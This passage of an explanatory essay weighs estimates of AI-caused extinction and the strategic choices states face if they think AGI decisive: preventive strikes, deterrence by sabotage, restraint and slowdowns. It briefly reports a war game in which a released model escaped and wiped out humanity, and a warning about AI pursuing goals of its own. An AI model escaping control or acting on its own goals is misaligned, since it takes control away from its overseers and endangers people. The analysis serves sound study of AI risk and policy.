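| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years | "High risk" |

These figures are responses to different questions, so disagreement explains only part of the gap between them. Someone could consistently think a takeover fairly likely and extinction unlikely. The two surveys are also older, and their participants might give higher figures now, after three more years of progress.

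The wording of a question also affects the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked another group of researchers how likely the same outcomes were to result from people failing to control AI. The median doubled to 10 percent, though it should have been lower because losing control is only one way AI could cause those outcomes. The estimates therefore suggest that researchers are concerned, but they do not measure the risk precisely.

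Selection can also make a group look more worried than the field as a whole. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think the danger is very high. If half of those 100 go into safety research but only one in twenty of the other 900 do, 50 of the 95 safety researchers will hold a view shared by only 10 percent of all AI researchers. Reporters may add to this effect by quoting the most striking numbers. Selection can also make the staff of AI companies look less worried than the field, since people who think the companies are reckless may refuse to work for them or resign.

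Christiano and Hubinger may still be right. They have spent years on the problem, and Hubinger works at a company with unreleased models that outsiders can't study. But their work hasn't given them experience in predicting human extinction, which nobody has. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, includes experts' estimates only for the causes that have them.

The superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions, but they have been poor at predicting AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

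This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of the danger, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a forecaster gave superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 2 percent chance if it did, for a total risk of 0.4 percent. Raising the first number to 90 percent raises the total to only 1.8 percent. To get above 10 percent, the forecaster would also have to think extinction much more likely once superintelligence arrives, and a wrong guess about a mathematics contest gives them little reason to think that. In a later review of the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much they worried about extinction.

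Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI would help people. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of beginners would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. In the trial, AI made no clear difference to the success rate. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still overestimate what it will change outside a computer.

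### Why a small probability can matter

An unlikely disaster can still deserve a lot of attention if it would be bad enough. In October, a Lancet study made this case about the malicious use of AI and nuclear war, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 82 million lives, more than die from all causes in a year. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent implies an expected loss of about 31 million.

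The same arithmetic applies to policy decisions. Suppose that delaying AGI by a year would cause a million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.98 percent.

But nobody can measure a change that small. The delay would save an expected 8.2 million lives if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, but only 8,200 if it lowered it by 0.0001 points, far fewer than the delay would lose. It might even raise the chance of extinction, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

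The problem gets worse if the calculation includes future generations. If 100 trillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth 100,000 lives, and someone could claim a chance that small for almost any policy. Philosophers call an extreme version "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. A large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little you believe the stranger. Most people conclude that the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.

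This is a good reason to ignore made-up one-in-a-billion chances. It is a less convincing reason to ignore the risk from AI, because the estimates here run from about one in 260 to more than one in ten. It applies better to claims that a particular policy would change those odds by a tiny amount.

Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development, saying that people care too much about the likely benefits to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would be worth taking even if AI posed no danger, so the case for them doesn't depend on knowing whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 10 percent.

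## What states do if they believe AGI is decisive

Governments have to decide what to do about AGI before anyone knows whether it would be decisive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that peace therefore depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that AGI could not disarm a nuclear power, a government that expects a rival to manage it might attack first.

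False beliefs have helped start wars. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq didn't have. Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought waiting would be worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders thinking the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

He is mainly concerned with preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power stations, AI models, and the people who build or fund them. The methods could range from missiles to hacking and assassination. A country that already had AGI might also attack to stop others from getting it.

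Mueller doesn't think such a war is likely. Many governments hate or fear one another, but few go to war, and he sees no obvious reason why AI should change that unless leaders come to think it makes the world much more dangerous. China might even let the United States build AGI first and then copy the American research. It would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to destroy them.

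### Waiting or striking

A simple model shows which beliefs matter most. Suppose a country's leaders think there is a probability $p$ that a rival's AI project will give it an advantage that costs them $L$ a year for $T$ years. An attack has a probability $s$ of stopping the project, and it costs $C$, which includes the risk of a wider war. On average, attacking is better than waiting if

$$s \times p \times L \times T > C.$$

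In the table, the leaders put both probabilities at 50 percent and the cost of attacking at 30.

| Advantage they expect the rival to gain | Loss per year | Years | Average loss that an attack prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and brief | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Large and brief | 10 | 3 | 7.5 | Wait |
| Small and lasting | 2 | 30 | 15 | Wait |
| Large and lasting | 10 | 30 | 75 | Strike |

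Only an advantage that is both large and lasting justifies an attack here, so telling a rival that the winner will dominate for a century is dangerous. The leaders should attack if they think the probability of such an advantage is above 20 percent, but they have only their own estimate of that probability. If the true probability is 1 percent and their advisers persuade them that it is 50 percent, they will accept a loss of 30 to prevent an average loss of 1.5.

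Nuclear weapons make waiting much more attractive. If an attack carried an extra 10 percent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from attacking would rise from 30 to 130, and the leaders would need to be about 87 percent sure before attacking.

Cheap attacks are harder to prevent. A cyberattack that cost 1 and had only a 5 percent chance of success would be worth trying if leaders put the probability of a large and lasting advantage above 7 percent. Mueller adds that threats of retaliation don't work well against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. However, attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage.

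### What governments have said and spent

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A year later, Congress used its annual defence bill to order the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. This shows that Congress takes AGI seriously, but a committee costs very little and does not commit the US to a race.

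President Trump's language has been more ambitious. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes him calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the foreword to his July 2025 AI plan. But the plan didn't mention AGI, and Dean Ball, who worked on it, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely. The White House wanted to beat China in AI but didn't accept the main argument that winning would be decisive.

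Croxton reported that by September 2026 Trump had started calling AI "Super intelligence". Two months later he sounded more worried about it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

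Most of the money for AI comes from companies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of the country's output. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were capped at $200 million each. Even if all four received the full amount, the total of $800 million would be about 0.1 percent of that private spending.

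This comparison leaves out secret programmes and help that costs the government little, such as faster permits for power plants. But companies are spending this money mainly because they expect customers to pay for AI, so their spending is poor evidence that the US government thinks the first country with AGI will dominate the rest.

China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" guidelines set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. None of these targets requires AGI. Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide AI development in China as it does in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference partly to government policy and partly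 to limits on China's industry.

Some Chinese developers are more ambitious. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. But the article didn't call for slowing AI development, and it may not signal a change in policy.

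So neither government is publicly acting as if it were certain that the first AGI would be decisive. A government that was certain would probably take over its leading laboratories and guard them like nuclear weapons plants.

### What happened in the war games

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started classified exercises on AGI in 2022. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and played American and Chinese strategies against each other. Sullivan has not disclosed the results.

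RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a similar exercise. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. The players had to advise the president on how to respond.

The players first had to decide whether they believed that AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage, and whether they believed it would endanger humanity. Many wanted the government to be able to answer the first question quickly. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to recommend aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

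Players with the same information recommended different policies because they had different beliefs about AGI, which fits Mueller's argument well. But six runs of a game can't show what a real president would do. The bypassed procedures are the most worrying detail, because those procedures give officials a chance to find out that they are wrong.

A game called Intelligence Rising ended much worse. TIME watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play it in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Neither side spent much on safety, and in 2027 one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model escaped and wiped out humanity. The game's designers think dangerous AI is likely within a few years and built that belief into the rules. The ending is therefore weak evidence about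 the real world. The players' refusal to trust one another is more informative, because the rules allowed them to cooperate.

### Is speed the danger?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make war more likely. Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments don't know how close their rivals are or what they intend. She compares it to the early nuclear age, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period if countries could see roughly what their rivals were doing, for example by tracking their chips and electricity use. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, which might prevent some misunderstandings.

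Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. In 2025 he noted that companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. He expects governments to cut corners in the same way. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that people can't stop the fighting, much as trading programs caused a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

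If the chance of war is 2 percent a year, the total risk over a 20-year approach to AGI is about 33 percent. Over a five-year approach with the same yearly risk, it is about 10 percent. But if racing raises the yearly risk to 8 percent, the five-year total is about 34 percent, so the shorter approach does not make war less likely.

So far the world has had more of the speed Brundage fears than the clarity Kreps wants, because AI companies keep so much secret. More clarity would reassure a country that had overestimated its rival, but it would give a country more reason to attack if it learned that its rival was about to gain a lasting advantage.

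### Racing and threatening sabotage

The simplest response is to try to win the race. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think democracies have a "narrow window" to pull ahead by building more computing power. This makes sense if somebody will dominate AI anyway. But a race for dominance gives the losing country more reason to attack, and Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do, though he admits that the US government may have little influence over such claims because AI companies gain by exaggerating.

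Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the fear of attack to keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, either covertly or by damaging its data centres. Every country would expect this, so none would try. They also want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

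The threat works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous and can then stop it. That would be hard in the United States, where several companies have data centres spread across the country. Destroying one data centre would not necessarily destroy the model, because there could be copies elsewhere. A country might also hide its work in response to the threat, which would make others less certain about what it was doing.

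Threatening to sabotage an attacker's AI in return may not deter the attack. A country that is behind in the race has less to lose from such an exchange, and Mueller compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. He thinks the leading country would have to threaten something worse, but a threat to start a larger war over a hacked computer may not be believable.

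Stokes wants the United States to prepare for the possibility that China gets close to AGI first. He called for espionage, cyber and military options, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), a republished South China Morning Post report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him suggesting that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He warns that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, from the French technology site Developpez.

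William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on how China might use its data centres "the height of recklessness". Iran has already bombed data centres, though, hitting Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether anyone would dare to bomb a data centre in China.

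Planning for strikes doesn't mean recommending them, and an exercise might convince officials that strikes are a bad idea. But public talk of bombing China's data centres gives Beijing a reason to hide and protect them, and perhaps to make similar plans.

### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller would rather make attacks less useful than try to win the race or slow it down. Their Rideout strategy would help the American AI industry survive sabotage and would develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

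In the earlier example, protecting data centres might cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 percent. The rival would then have to be more than 50 percent sure of a large and lasting American advantage before an attack made sense, up from 20 percent. Protection would discourage an attack whether or not the rival trusted the United States. Unlike new missiles, it also poses little direct threat to anyone.

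However, the United States would have to pay for the protection before knowing whether it was needed. Spare data centres and stricter security cost money and slow research, so companies may resist them. An attacker can then look for whatever the companies left unprotected. Rideout also does little to reduce a rival's fear of what the United States will do with AGI. If China expected American AGI to be decisive, it might see a well-protected project as a reason to attack before the defences were finished.

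### Promising restraint

To address that fear, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States show it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They think this can work without perfect trust, because a rival has several reasons to doubt that it is in danger.

Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 70 percent chance that AI could provide a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get that advantage if it exists, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's government. The chance of all three is 21 percent, just above the threshold for attacking in the earlier example. If American promises cut the last figure to 40 percent, the total falls to about 17 percent, which is below the threshold, so China waits. The promises need to last only until China catches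 up or finds another way to protect itself.

A promise is more believable if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. The United States could make public commitments, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or limit who can order their use in war. But a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and a later president might not share the intentions of the president who made the promise. American voters might even reward a leader who broke a promise to China. Patell and Guest admit that it would be hard to make restraint believable if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such power.

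Technical measures could make it harder for the United States to break its word, but the most effective ones may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Deliberately leaving American data centres open to attack might reassure China, though Mueller points out that this conflicts with protecting them. Companies can also undermine a government's promises without meaning to. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system as a sign of American state power, even though a private company had built it.

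### Slowing down

A country could also reduce a rival's fear by developing AI more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The leading American laboratories would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

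Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. The more common objection is that China would catch up. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* of often hearing that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

One 90-day wait would use up less than half of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for American models. Three such waits would use up all of it if China didn't slow down. The lead might shrink by less than this, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. The waits would also give testers time to find problems that would go unfixed in a faster race.

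An agreement with China would remove most of this cost, but each country would need to know that the other was keeping it. Brundage thinks this is possible for the most advanced AI, because training it takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and check that a country had accounted for how it used most of them. He also suggests rewards for countries that comply, such as access to better chips, and sanctions for those that don't.

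Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in the same collection. They argue that civilian and military AI look so similar that inspectors could tell them apart only by examining systems that governments and companies want to keep secret. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use distinctive hardware or markings. Checking the size of a training run should be easier than checking what an army does with the finished model, so a slowdown may be more practical than a ban on military AI. But as software improves, a country will need fewer chips to train a dangerous model, and inspectors will learn less from counting chips.

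The claim that China won't slow down is also less certain than it sounds. A paper from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that high-level talks with the United States should include AI safety because some of AI's dangers cross borders. *Qiushi*'s warning and the promised "joint guardrails" suggest that Beijing might discuss limits, but neither commits China to any.
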